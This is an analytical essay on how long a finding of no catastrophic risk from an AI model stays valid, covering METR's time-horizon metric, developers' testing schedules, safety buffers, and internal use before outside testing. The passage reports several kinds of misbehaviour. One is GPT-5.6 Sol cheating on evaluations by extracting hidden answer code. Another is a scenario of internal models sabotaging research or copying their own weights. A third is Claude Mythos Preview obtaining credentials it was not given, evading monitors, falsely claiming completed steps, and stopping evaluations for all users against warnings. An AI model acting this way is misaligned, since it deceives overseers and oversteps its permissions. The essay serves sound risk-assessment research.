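# How long a finding of no catastrophic risk from an AI model stays valid

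## What a no-catastrophic-risk conclusion covers and what makes it out of date

A no-catastrophic-risk conclusion (from here on, a *conclusion*) is a published judgment that an AI model does not pose catastrophic risk through the dangers its examiners looked at. The examiners may work for the developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or for an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do without human help. They test one version of the model, usually over a few weeks. The developer meanwhile keeps using the model, training it further and building its replacement. Every conclusion therefore has a *lifetime*, the period during which people can rely on it, and the test alone doesn't determine its length.

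Conclusions also tend to be narrower than headlines suggest. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic judged the sabotage risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low but not negligible. Sabotage here meant autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In a November 2025 report, METR called OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on its predecessor. That judgment did not cover misuse by people, chemical and biological weapons, persuasion, or whether the model had the aims OpenAI intended.

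### Measuring what a model can do alone

An autonomy evaluation tests how much a model can do without a person steering it. Evaluators connect the model to a *scaffold*, a program that gives it tools and returns the results of each action. They then give the model a task and let it work until it submits an answer or runs out of budget.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, turned such tests into a single number. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the shortest is to pick out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person about three seconds; the longest take 30 hours. Skilled professionals did most of the tasks against the clock, and the average time of the successful attempts (a geometric mean) became the task's length. The researchers then ran each AI model about eight times on each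 task, recorded success or failure, and fitted a curve:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$t$ is the human time for the task, and each model has its own fitted $h$ and $\beta$. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero, and $\sigma(0)$ is one half. So $h$ is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, called the model's *50% time horizon*. $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For an invented model with a horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 0.86, using natural logarithms, the curve predicts a 77% chance of success on a half-hour task and 23% on an eight-hour one. The predicted chance is 80% for a task of about 24 minutes, a fifth of the horizon. This is in line with the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues found between the 50% and 80% horizons of real models.

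People often misread the time horizon, which measures how hard a task is in human working time. An AI agent typically finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would. Its success rate also varies among tasks of the same length, so the horizon doesn't mean it has a 50% chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Human working time here means the time taken by somebody new to the project. On a small set of METR's own code fixes, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

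The best models' horizon matters for how long a finding stays valid because it has grown steadily, from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for o3 (April 2025). Kwa and colleagues fitted a *doubling time* (how long that horizon takes to double) of 207 days (about seven months), with signs of faster growth since 2024. They trusted this growth rate more than the horizon of any single model, since a set of tasks that happened to be too easy or too hard would shift all the models' horizons together.

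The level is much less certain. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimated that the error is usually about a factor of two in each direction. The error was larger for the strongest models because few tasks were still hard enough for them to fail. In the same note, METR estimated that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. It moved to a larger set of tasks that month, but by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours on the new set were unreliable.

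### From a horizon to a judgment about catastrophe

A model's time horizon in hours has no obvious connection to catastrophic risk, so evaluators have to explain how the two are related. They name a danger, estimate how capable a model would have to be to cause it, and show that the model is less capable than that.

METR's 2025 reports dealt mainly with two dangers. *Automated AI research* means AI systems speeding up AI development so much that progress could run out of control. METR set the threshold at making researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI. *Rogue replication* means AI systems obtaining and keeping the resources to run independently of humans and avoid shutdown. METR treats both as precursors of an AI takeover. If models can do neither, it thinks the risk of takeover is probably low, though it allows that a takeover could happen without either.

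METR argued that speeding up AI research tenfold would require close to full automation of engineering, with very little oversight. Reading, correcting and understanding AI-written code takes, at least in some areas, more than a tenth of the time people would have needed to write it, so they can't become ten times faster while checking the work in that detail. A rogue agent trying to replicate itself would have to get past police and fraud-prevention teams who are looking for it. METR expected this to take far more reliability, on far more complicated operations, than its benchmark tasks require.

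Neither argument produces a number of hours at which the danger starts, so METR had to judge that from experience with earlier agents. It assumed that benchmark scores overstate agents' abilities, because it had seen agents solve hour-long coding problems and then make catastrophic errors in stocking a vending machine. Tests a year later, in November 2026, still gave this assumption some support. They included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported.

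Sometimes the test score itself is unreliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same scaffold, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding those runs gave 71 hours, with an error range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR endorsed none of these figures. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-run trend. That inference seems reasonable, but it relies more on where models in general should be by June 2026 than on a measurement of this one.

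All of this reasoning depends on the model being unable to cause a catastrophe. METR said in the GPT-5.6 Sol report that it tested capability and not alignment because it thought capability was the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models. It expected alignment to matter more as models improve.

### Five premises and an invented calendar

Suppose a company called Larch releases a model on 1 June. The same day, an evaluator publishes its conclusion that the model poses no catastrophic risk. The next test is due on 1 December. Five premises must hold for the conclusion to be true in June and still true in November, and Larch's calendar for the year can show how each might fail.

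A conclusion of no catastrophic risk covers the model in use only if that model is the checkpoint that was tested. A *checkpoint* is a version of a model saved at one point in its training, and evaluators get one or a few. Larch's schedule sends a checkpoint to the evaluator on 12 May and lists one more week of training on 20 May, so the public gets a model that nobody outside Larch has tested. Real schedules can be similar. OpenAI gave METR an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on the 7th. METR learned on the 11th that the second checkpoint was final. On the 12th it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. METR reran them, and the model came out a week later.

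The second premise is that no dangerous use of the model came before the test, since a test can't undo what has already happened. Larch's engineers start using the new model to write training code on 20 March, so they have been using it for nearly eight weeks when the evaluator gets access in May. *Internal use*, meaning a developer's use of a model for its own work, matters a great deal for the two dangers that METR examined, because both can arise before any release. For example, a model can speed up AI research while only its developer is using it.

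Next comes growth. "1 December: next evaluation." Until then, capability has to grow by less than the *margin*, the distance between what the evaluator measured and the level at which the danger would begin. If horizons double at a steady pace, the lifetime follows from the margin:

$$\text{lifetime} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{horizon at which danger begins}}{\text{measured horizon}}\right) - \text{internal head start}$$

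The *internal head start* is how far, in time, the developer's unreleased models are ahead of its public ones. Say the evaluator measured four hours and puts the danger at 32. That is a factor of eight, or three doublings. At seven months each they take 21 months, and a head start of two months leaves 19. December looks safe. Now let the measurement be off by the usual factor of two, so that the true horizon is eight hours, and let the doubling time be three months. Two doublings take six months, the head start takes away two, and the conclusion runs out at the start of October with the next test still two months off. None of these inputs is outlandish, and small changes in them move the answer from a year and a half to four months. (METR's own forecast of late 2025 worked along these lines, with a deliberately pessimistic growth rate and an allowance for the head start.)

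That calculation assumes that progress stays on trend. An entry such as "15 August: new training method; internal scores jump in two weeks" would record a *trend break*, a rise in capability clearly faster than the past trend predicts. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR wrote that it could not rule out a trend break, whether from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power. Setting a lifetime for the conclusion requires only the weaker assumption that somebody would notice a jump and withdraw the conclusion. But in August only people who work at Larch can see its scores. METR wrote in 2025 that it hoped to work with developers to set up ways of catching such breaks early.

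Sceptics of any stated lifetime dispute this premise. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a few months, because nobody knows whether AI that improves AI will suddenly produce far more powerful systems. If Cotra is right, estimating the doubling time more carefully doesn't help much, because the uncertainty is about whether the curve still applies.

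The last premise is that tools, permissions and safeguards stay as they were. It is probably the easiest to break by accident. On 3 September, Larch began allowing the model to approve code changes without human sign-off. That broke the premise, even though Larch hadn't retrained anything and the benchmark scores hadn't changed since June. Changing the tools alone can also change a score. When METR swapped its own scaffold for OpenAI's Codex, its preliminary estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon dropped from well over two hours to under one hour. A better scaffold could presumably raise the estimate.

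METR took its information about the model's permissions from OpenAI and assumed it was true without verifying it independently. OpenAI stated that it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and that the model could not perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. These statements described OpenAI's practice in November 2025, which the company could change at any time.

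### Conclusions about a model and about a company

Besides judging a single model, an evaluator can judge whether anything a company has, released or not, poses catastrophic risk over a period, such as June to December. METR now does both, and its web page *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists them separately. Each evaluation report has a model name and a date, such as GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, while each risk assessment exercise has a span of months, such as February to March 2026. METR announced in its *Progress Report* (2025) that it would periodically assess each company "as an entity", and developers have since begun to publish their own company-level reports.

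When the conclusion is about a company rather than one model, it matters less which checkpoint the evaluator received in May, because the conclusion also covers the versions before and after it. It covers the internal use in the spring as well, if the period goes back that far. But the evaluator has to know about every model the company has, which requires a kind of access that testing one finished model does not.

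A conclusion about a company's models still becomes outdated, and the models it covers can be months old by the time it is published. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's "July 15th models" had been low, though it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The review came out nearly four months after the date of those models. That gap is more than half a doubling if the doubling time is seven months, and almost a whole doubling if it is four.

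## 2023 and 2024: testing again after a set amount of compute or time

The first company policies on catastrophic risk, from 2023 and 2024, set when a developer had to test a model again, but gave no expiry date for a finding of no catastrophic risk. If each new test comes before the last finding stops being valid, the developer always has a valid finding to rely on and doesn't need to know exactly how long each one lasts.

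Anthropic (2023) set out a schedule of this kind in version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at level 2, meaning that it posed no risk of catastrophe yet but might show early signs of dangerous abilities. Level 3 began where a model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model outgrew the security measures it had in place. (It dropped the pause commitment in 2026 and introduced regular risk reports, as the research centre GovAI noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.)

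To check whether a model was approaching level 3, Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and also every three months. *Effective compute* is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the computation, a run that uses it with the same computation as before has twice the effective compute. The compute rule covered larger and more efficient training runs, while the three-month rule covered fine-tuning and tools, which can make a finished model more capable without another run.

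### A buffer wider than the interval

Testing at intervals works only if the tests give a warning before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic therefore aimed for a *safety buffer*, meaning that the tests should give that warning while a model's effective compute was still only a sixth of the level that worried the company.

If a model with an effective compute of 1 doesn't set off the warning tests, the danger should lie above 6. The next test comes at 4. If that one is clean too, the danger should lie above 24, and the following test comes at 16. The two clean results cover 1 to 6 and 4 to 24, so they overlap between 4 and 6. In the worst case, the model at 1 was only just short of setting off a warning and reaches 4 before anyone notices, which leaves a factor of 1.5 before the danger. Anthropic made the buffer (a factor of 6) larger than the testing interval (a factor of 4) so that training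 could safely continue during evaluations.

For autonomy, the warning tests were tasks that would take an expert about two to eight hours. The policy listed five placeholder tasks, including adding a feature to web software and building a simple worm that spreads to badly secured machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that a 10% success rate could easily be raised much higher. Passing half the tasks set off the warning. Anthropic chose this threshold to create the buffer, but the policy includes no calculation linking it to a factor of six. Anthropic also conceded in the policy that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do.

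Anthropic also planned what to do if its conclusion turned out to be wrong. If training had already carried a model past the next level, the company would lock down the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and its leadership would decide whether to delete them. If a model already on sale proved able to pass the tests because the evaluators had failed to bring out its full abilities, Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected the buffer to make a full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

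### The first intervals at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. OpenAI would test "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The framework set no fixed number of months between tests, but the team responsible had to report to the company's leadership every month. Anthropic's interval was a fourfold increase in effective compute, though Anthropic had suggested that a twofold interval might suit more dangerous models later on.

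Unusually, the breakthrough clause calls for a test after a trend break, without waiting for a set amount of compute or time. In one scenario OpenAI imagines, such a break occurs when its staff discover a much better way of prompting. They now forecast that a model still in training will reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk within six months. The clause still depends on someone recognising the breakthrough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, worried that OpenAI's approach of learning from each release would fail to anticipate what was coming in the most dangerous situations, where something discontinuous happens.

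Google DeepMind published the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024 but didn't expect to have it in operation until early 2025. The company said it was "aiming" to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. A critical post, *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, objected that this interval was an aim and not a commitment. Google also wanted to be confident that a model would trigger its early warning tests before coming within a sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a dangerous capability. These tests were forerunners of the alert thresholds it uses in 2026. The buffer they gave was only as wide as the interval between tests. A model that fell just short of the warning at one test could therefore be about to reach the dangerous capability when the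 next was due, and evaluators would have no time to run that test unless training stopped.

### From compute to months

How long a fourfold rise takes depends on how fast effective compute grows. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the revised version of 15 October 2024, has an estimate in a footnote. From about 2018 to May 2024, the computation used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year. Better algorithms were worth another factor of 2.8. Improvements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools, were worth about 3, which Anthropic called an informal estimate. Multiplied together, these come to roughly 35-fold a year. If effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ a year, the number of months it takes to grow by a factor of $k$ is

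$$\text{months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

At 35-fold growth a year, a fourfold rise takes about 4.7 months. Leaving out post-training lowers the yearly growth to 4.2 × 2.8, or nearly 12-fold, so a fourfold rise takes about 6.7 months. The same calculation can be done for the other schedules.

| Schedule | Rise that calls for a test | Months at 35-fold a year | Months without post-training | Calendar rule |
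|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | more than 2x | 2.3 | 3.4 | none for tests, monthly reports |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x | 4.7 | 6.7 | 3 months |
| Google, May 2024 | 6x | 6.0 | 8.7 | 3 months of fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4x | 4.7 | 6.7 | 6 months of post-training |

The column that applies to Anthropic depends on its definition of effective compute. In 2023 that definition included better fine-tuning methods, so 4.7 months is the fairer reading. By October 2024 Anthropic was defining effective compute by the performance of a *pretrained* model, one that has been through only the main training run, which suggests 6.7 months. If the definitions are read literally, the fourfold threshold stayed the same but took about two months longer to reach under the new policy.

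By the same calculation, the 2023 policy implied a lifetime of six months, though it didn't state one. A sixfold buffer lasts that long if compute grows 35-fold a year. This is the lifetime formula for time horizons applied to compute, with the buffer as the margin and no allowance for an internal head start.

These estimates are rough. In November 2023, Anthropic's chief executive put the growth of available computation at eightfold a year (Amodei 2023, *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*). With 8 in place of 4.2, a fourfold rise in effective compute takes about four months. Yearly averages also hide uneven growth at individual companies. One very large training run can produce a fourfold rise in a short time, and testing only at set intervals would miss it. At the average pace, though, Anthropic's three-month rule would have required testing first, after effective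 compute had grown only about 2.4-fold.

### The October 2024 revision

The new policy replaced the three-month rule. Anthropic would now "routinely" check whether a model was notably more capable than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. A model counted as notably more capable if it had four times the effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Anthropic used time because it had no better measure of those improvements. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the company's responsible scaling officer ordered it.

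Anthropic said that testing every three months had pushed its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and over improving their methods. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, writing that the science of evaluations was too immature to predict confidently the exact buffer it needed. Instead, evaluators had to argue that the model was far enough from the danger, and to include an informal forecast of how much its results would improve before the next round through further training and better use of the model. The forecast was an improvement because it gave Anthropic's chief executive and board a claim about the months until the next test, as well as a result from the day of testing.

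If effective compute, counting post-training, grows 35-fold a year, it grows 5.9-fold over the longer, six-month interval, almost exactly the buffer that Anthropic had just removed. With the month or so that Anthropic allowed for finishing the tests and reaching a decision, the growth is eightfold. So the new schedule was safe only if the real margin was wider than the old buffer, and Anthropic no longer gave a figure for that margin.

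The margin also depends on where a company sets the threshold for danger. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, passing half of the two-to-eight-hour tasks would have moved a model to level 3. In 2024 Anthropic decided that this ability didn't require level 3 safeguards and made it a checkpoint that led to more testing and preparation. That decision may well have been correct, but it moved existing models further from the threshold without any change in the models.

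A post called *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* complained that the new timing rule was weaker than the original. The critic objected that "routinely" has no fixed meaning, and wanted a plain commitment to a comprehensive test at least every six months. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy already amounted to that. Another commenter thought the new wording was more workable, because the old rule seemed to require each round of testing to finish within three months of the last, and nobody knows in advance how long a thorough round will take. The critic accepted six months for the time being, but thought that once models came closer to being dangerous, a clean result from the last six months would no longer be reassuring enough and the developer should test the final model before release.

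When Anthropic announced the new policy, it admitted that it had already missed one of its own testing deadlines by three days. It had also left out some standard ways of getting better performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The critic agreed that better technique would probably not have carried the model across a threshold, but didn't believe Anthropic's claim that the tests were unlikely to have substantially underestimated the model's abilities. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team conceded that the tests had significantly underestimated them, but said the model was far enough from the thresholds that the risk of crossing them was low.

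The arithmetic supports Anthropic on the delay, because effective compute grows by about 3% in three days. The weak technique is more worrying because it affects the measurement used to estimate the margin. If testers don't know how much ability they failed to bring out, they can't be very sure how much margin is left.

### What the buffer takes for granted

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) criticized the buffer itself in two papers at the end of 2024. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions behind using tests of a current model to judge whether a future one is safe. Developers look for *precursor capabilities*, weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. For this to work, the precursors must exist, they must appear first, and they must appear early enough for developers to run a test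 in between.

Their other paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), shows the overlapping safe stretches as bars that fade as training goes on, because confidence falls with distance from the last test. It then compares the intended case with two ways the schedule can fail. Anthropic's fourfold schedule, with tests at 1, 4 and 16 units of compute, can serve as a numerical example of these cases.

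In the intended case, the precursor appears at 3 and the danger at 18. The test at 4 finds the precursor, and the developer can stop and prepare well before the danger appears. If the precursor instead appears at 5 and the danger at 12, the test at 4 finds neither, and the model is already dangerous by the next test, at 16. Barnett and Thiergart describe this as testing too infrequently. With OpenAI's twofold interval, a test at 8 would have found the precursor.

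Suppose instead that the precursor and the danger both appear at 10. Then there is no warning period, and more frequent tests would only shorten the time a dangerous model goes unnoticed. Barnett and Thiergart suggest this could happen if some third factor produces both abilities at once. A better way of using existing models could also make both appear together.

The way a model is used can greatly change how it scores. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a class of memory bugs. With a new scaffold from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Its effective compute, measured on the pretrained model, had not changed, so a rule based on compute would not have required a new test. The two results came out about two months apart, in April and June 2024, so even a developer testing every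 three months could have found no risk before the new scaffold appeared and not tested again until after it did. The benchmark was narrow, and exploiting prepared bugs is far from causing a catastrophe, but the results are still strong evidence that a low score can be very wrong.

Barnett and Thiergart thought some assumptions were stronger than others. Developers could probably keep track of what goes into better models, such as computation, data and algorithms, if regulators required honest reports. Some abilities also come in a predictable order: a model will likely manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they saw no rigorous way to show this in general, and no method for predicting the size of the gap between the easier ability and the harder one. A record of successful forecasts would help, but none existed, and there might not be many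 generations of models left in which to build one. They wanted regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, and to halt development where the justification was inadequate.

Anthropic had conceded part of this about a month earlier, when it dropped the sixfold buffer from its policy. But it kept its testing intervals, and Barnett and Thiergart argued that the revised policy still implicitly depended on a buffer. They seem to be right, because testing every six months is only reasonable if the danger is more than six months away, even if the policy doesn't state that margin.

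### How far gradual progress helps

The best evidence on the other side came out a few months later, when Kwa and colleagues reported that time horizons had grown steadily from 2019 to 2025. With a doubling time of 207 days, the horizon grows by about 36% in three months and 84% in six. Even if it doubled every three months, it would only quadruple between two tests six months apart. So if the danger appears at a time horizon more than four times that of the precursor, a test every six months should catch the precursor before the danger appears. On this evidence, testing too infrequently looks avoidable.

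But the trend describes an average over many tasks, and an average can rise smoothly even when individual abilities appear suddenly. GPT-5's mixed record on tasks of similar length shows how uneven a model's abilities can be. Amodei made the same distinction in 2023, saying that general improvement was predictable but that it was very hard to say when a model would acquire a particular skill, including a dangerous one. He compared this to a new model of car that might suddenly develop a dangerous power.

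Defenders of the buffer can answer that the autonomous dangers, such as rogue replication, require several different skills. Suppose an agent must complete a chain of steps without an error. If its reliability per step rises from 95% to 99%, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from under 1% to 37%, which looks like a sudden leap. But before the improvement it already had a 36% chance of completing 20 steps, so a test with 20-step chains would have given a warning.

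This works as long as the short tests involve the same kinds of steps as the dangerous activity. It fails if the danger depends on an untested step, or if the model finds a route that avoids the difficult steps. Barnett and Thiergart raised the second possibility for AI systems acting on their own, which might succeed in ways no human would try.

Barnett and Thiergart's argument is strongest against any specific buffer size. Nobody had observed a model go from harmless to catastrophic, so nobody could measure how far before that point a warning would come, and a sixfold buffer was a guess. Their argument is weaker as a prediction that there will be no warning, because they show that this could happen but give little reason to think it likely. The lack of proof that a warning would come is still a problem for a developer who claims that the risk is negligible. A larger buffer would reduce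 the danger of testing too infrequently. Barnett and Thiergart recommended much more conservative limits for a different reason, which was that models may be able to do far more in the real world than tests reveal. They also called for outside audits and better security, but admitted that they had no adequate alternative.

### Why autonomous AI is the harder case

Misuse requires a person with access to the model. Even if a dangerous ability appears suddenly during training, a thorough test of the finished model can still find it before release, and the developer can hold the model back. Evaluators need to find only what an attacker could find, and they have advantages over attackers, such as versions of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart therefore thought that evaluations could in principle settle the question of misuse, provided that nobody stole the weights. But they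 considered the companies' security far from good enough to guarantee that, and they thought the evaluations of 2024 would very likely miss important threats.

For an autonomous model, a test before release may be too late, because training and internal use could lead to a loss of control. Testing during training helps, but a sudden jump in ability would still go unseen between tests. Matching the best human attacker also isn't enough, because a model might use its own abilities better than the evaluators can, and it might deliberately do badly on a test. Developers can try to train that behaviour away, but only where people can supply examples of good performance, which rules out abilities that no human has.

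How much this mattered in 2024 is debatable. Anthropic had written in 2023 that even a level 3 model would be unlikely to survive in the real world or to overcome simple security measures, and models were still below that level. Evaluators have time to make mistakes when a model can't escape. The difference between misuse and autonomy grows as models get stronger.

Automated AI research is the hardest case for a testing schedule because it changes the growth rate the schedule assumes. Anthropic set one of its 2024 thresholds at the point where two years of average progress would fit into one, meaning effective compute would rise about 1,000-fold in a year. At that speed, a fourfold rise takes about 2.4 months, so the compute rule would require tests about twice as often as before. Under the six-month rule, the interval would stay the same, and effective compute could grow 32-fold between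 tests. The compute rule is therefore the better safeguard against acceleration if the developer can measure effective compute reliably, which Anthropic called an open research question.

Limits on release don't cover a speed-up of this kind. OpenAI barred deployment of models above medium risk, but defined deployment as release for outside impact. It limited further development only at the highest level of risk, so its own staff could keep using a high-risk model.

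## Early 2025: models in use inside the company before outside testing

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by METR, explains why waiting until just before release to test an AI model can be too late. Most products, such as cars, toys and drugs, mainly endanger the people who use them, so testing them before sale is early enough. METR thought that many developers' safety policies, and its own earlier evaluations, had focused on the moment of release.

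A powerful model can do great harm before any customer has it. METR described three ways this could happen: someone could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons, or the model could pursue unintended aims. An AI agent working inside the company might sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into supporting it. Some of this could happen during training.

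These dangers also end at different times. Withdrawing a model from sale stops customers from misusing it, and ending internal use stops the company's staff and its own agents from doing so. But METR pointed out that the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist, even if nobody trains the model further. So if a conclusion depends on good security, the security has to hold for as long as the company keeps the weights, even for models it never sells.

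METR called testing models at release probably necessary, because it can prevent harm from outside users, such as cybercrime or the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. But it objected to treating an unreleased model as completely safe.

METR wanted more work on measures that developers had neglected. It said they should forecast what a planned model will be able to do, and not build it if their safeguards would be inadequate. They should test earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and secure the weights of one model before developing a stronger one. METR also asked them to monitor both staff and AI agents inside the company, protect whistleblowers much better, and disclose dangerous capabilities, even in unreleased models. It conceded that secrecy gives some protection against theft.

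Earlier testing produces the first conclusion sooner, but that conclusion is already weeks or months old when the public gets the model, so less of its lifetime remains.

### The copy that stays inside

Three months later, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a long account of what internal use might look like. Stix and colleagues expected developers to test internal models less than public ones, because experienced outside testers and varied groups of users usually try a model only when it is being prepared for public release. Staff would then learn what the model can do by working with it, and might notice a safety problem only after something had gone wrong.

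They also expected looser restrictions on internal models. Safeguards often make a model less capable, and a developer's reputation is less at risk when only its staff use the model. Researchers commonly work with *helpful-only* versions, which comply even with harmful requests. An internal model might also have permissions that no customer's copy has. It might read the company's code and security arrangements, write most of the code for its successor, and add that code to the company's systems without a person's approval. In the extreme case, it could change its own weights or the systems that oversee it.

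This last kind of access matters most for a conclusion about the next model. Stix and colleagues described a loop in which a model helps researchers build a better one, which then takes over as the research assistant. If the first model secretly pursued aims of its own, it could influence the training of the second. An evaluator who tested the second model at release would be examining the result of work that nobody outside the company had checked, and the model might have learned to hide the problem.

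Much of this was speculation, as Stix and colleagues acknowledged, because developers published so little. A year later, Anthropic's documents supported part of it. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its staff used Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, widely for research, model training, security and safeguards, both with and without frequent human interaction. The model couldn't manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that Anthropic was assessing, so Anthropic couldn't rely on limited permissions alone. Anthropic also monitored this use and restricted it in other ways, so the situation was less severe than the worst case that Stix and colleagues described.

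### How long the gap lasts

Developers rarely publish the date on which their staff first used a model. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* reports that OpenAI also kept o1 secret for ten months. However, it notes that competition has since pushed companies to release models fairly soon after finishing them.

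Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, also thought that the internal period had become shorter, and gave GPT-5's three weeks of safety testing as an example. That figure is weak evidence because, as they say in a footnote, it covers only the time METR had with the model, and OpenAI may have been testing it for longer. For many models, even the length of outside evaluations is undisclosed, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that an AI model compiled and a person spot-checked.

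Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic made an early version available to staff on 24 February 2026 and announced the model's release to a limited group of organisations on 7 April. By then many of its partners had been using the model for "several weeks", according to an announcement quoted in the critical forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) mentions extensive internal use of the next generation before its release on 9 June but gives no starting date.

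OpenAI's dates are less complete. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes "multiple weeks" of looking for weaknesses before a limited preview on 26 June, and Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed* dates the public release to 9 July. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes another model, built to work alone for very long periods, that OpenAI had not yet released.

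| Model | First internal use | First known outside access | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | unknown | METR, three weeks before release | August 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | unknown | METR, 4 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | partners, several weeks before 7 April | 7 April 2026, limited |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | before release, start unknown | METR and others, before release | 9 June 2026 (Fable 5 to the public) |
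| GPT-5.6 Sol | before 26 June 2026 | METR, June 2026 | 26 June 2026, limited; 9 July, public |
| OpenAI's long-running model | by about May 2026 | none announced | unreleased on 20 July 2026 |

Mythos Preview was in internal use for six weeks before its announcement, less than the 60 days METR allowed for a developer's internal head start in its late-2025 forecast. The general public waited 15 weeks for a model of that class, Fable 5.

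Capability grows fairly little in six weeks. Time horizons grow by about 15% in that time if they double every 207 days, and by about 27% if they double every four months. An evaluator can subtract the six weeks from the finding's lifetime, but that doesn't address anything the model has already done during those weeks.

### Reviews before internal use

In February 2026, 13 months after METR's essay, Anthropic introduced a review of this kind. Before that, it let staff use a version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview had improved so much in training that Anthropic kept the first usable version out of its internal coding agents for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick checks. The team replayed a week of real coding requests from staff to see what the model would do, and looked for signs that it was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous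 abilities. Security specialists also tried to get it to steal its own weights.

The team found no coherent harmful goals, and the model refused to steal the weights. But they also found that it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor flagging them, and that it sometimes claimed to have taken steps it hadn't. They recommended going ahead, and Anthropic's research leadership reviewed the recommendation before lifting the block.

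Over the following weeks, Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents. One early version searched the memory of running programs and obtained credentials that Anthropic had chosen not to give it. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic found that the model was probably trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable means, and judged the risk manageable. But the company admitted that it had not known how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them, and that the 24-hour review had missed the most worrying behaviour.

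Rare behaviour is hard to catch in a day. If a behaviour occurs in a share $p$ of a model's responses, and the responses are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ of them is

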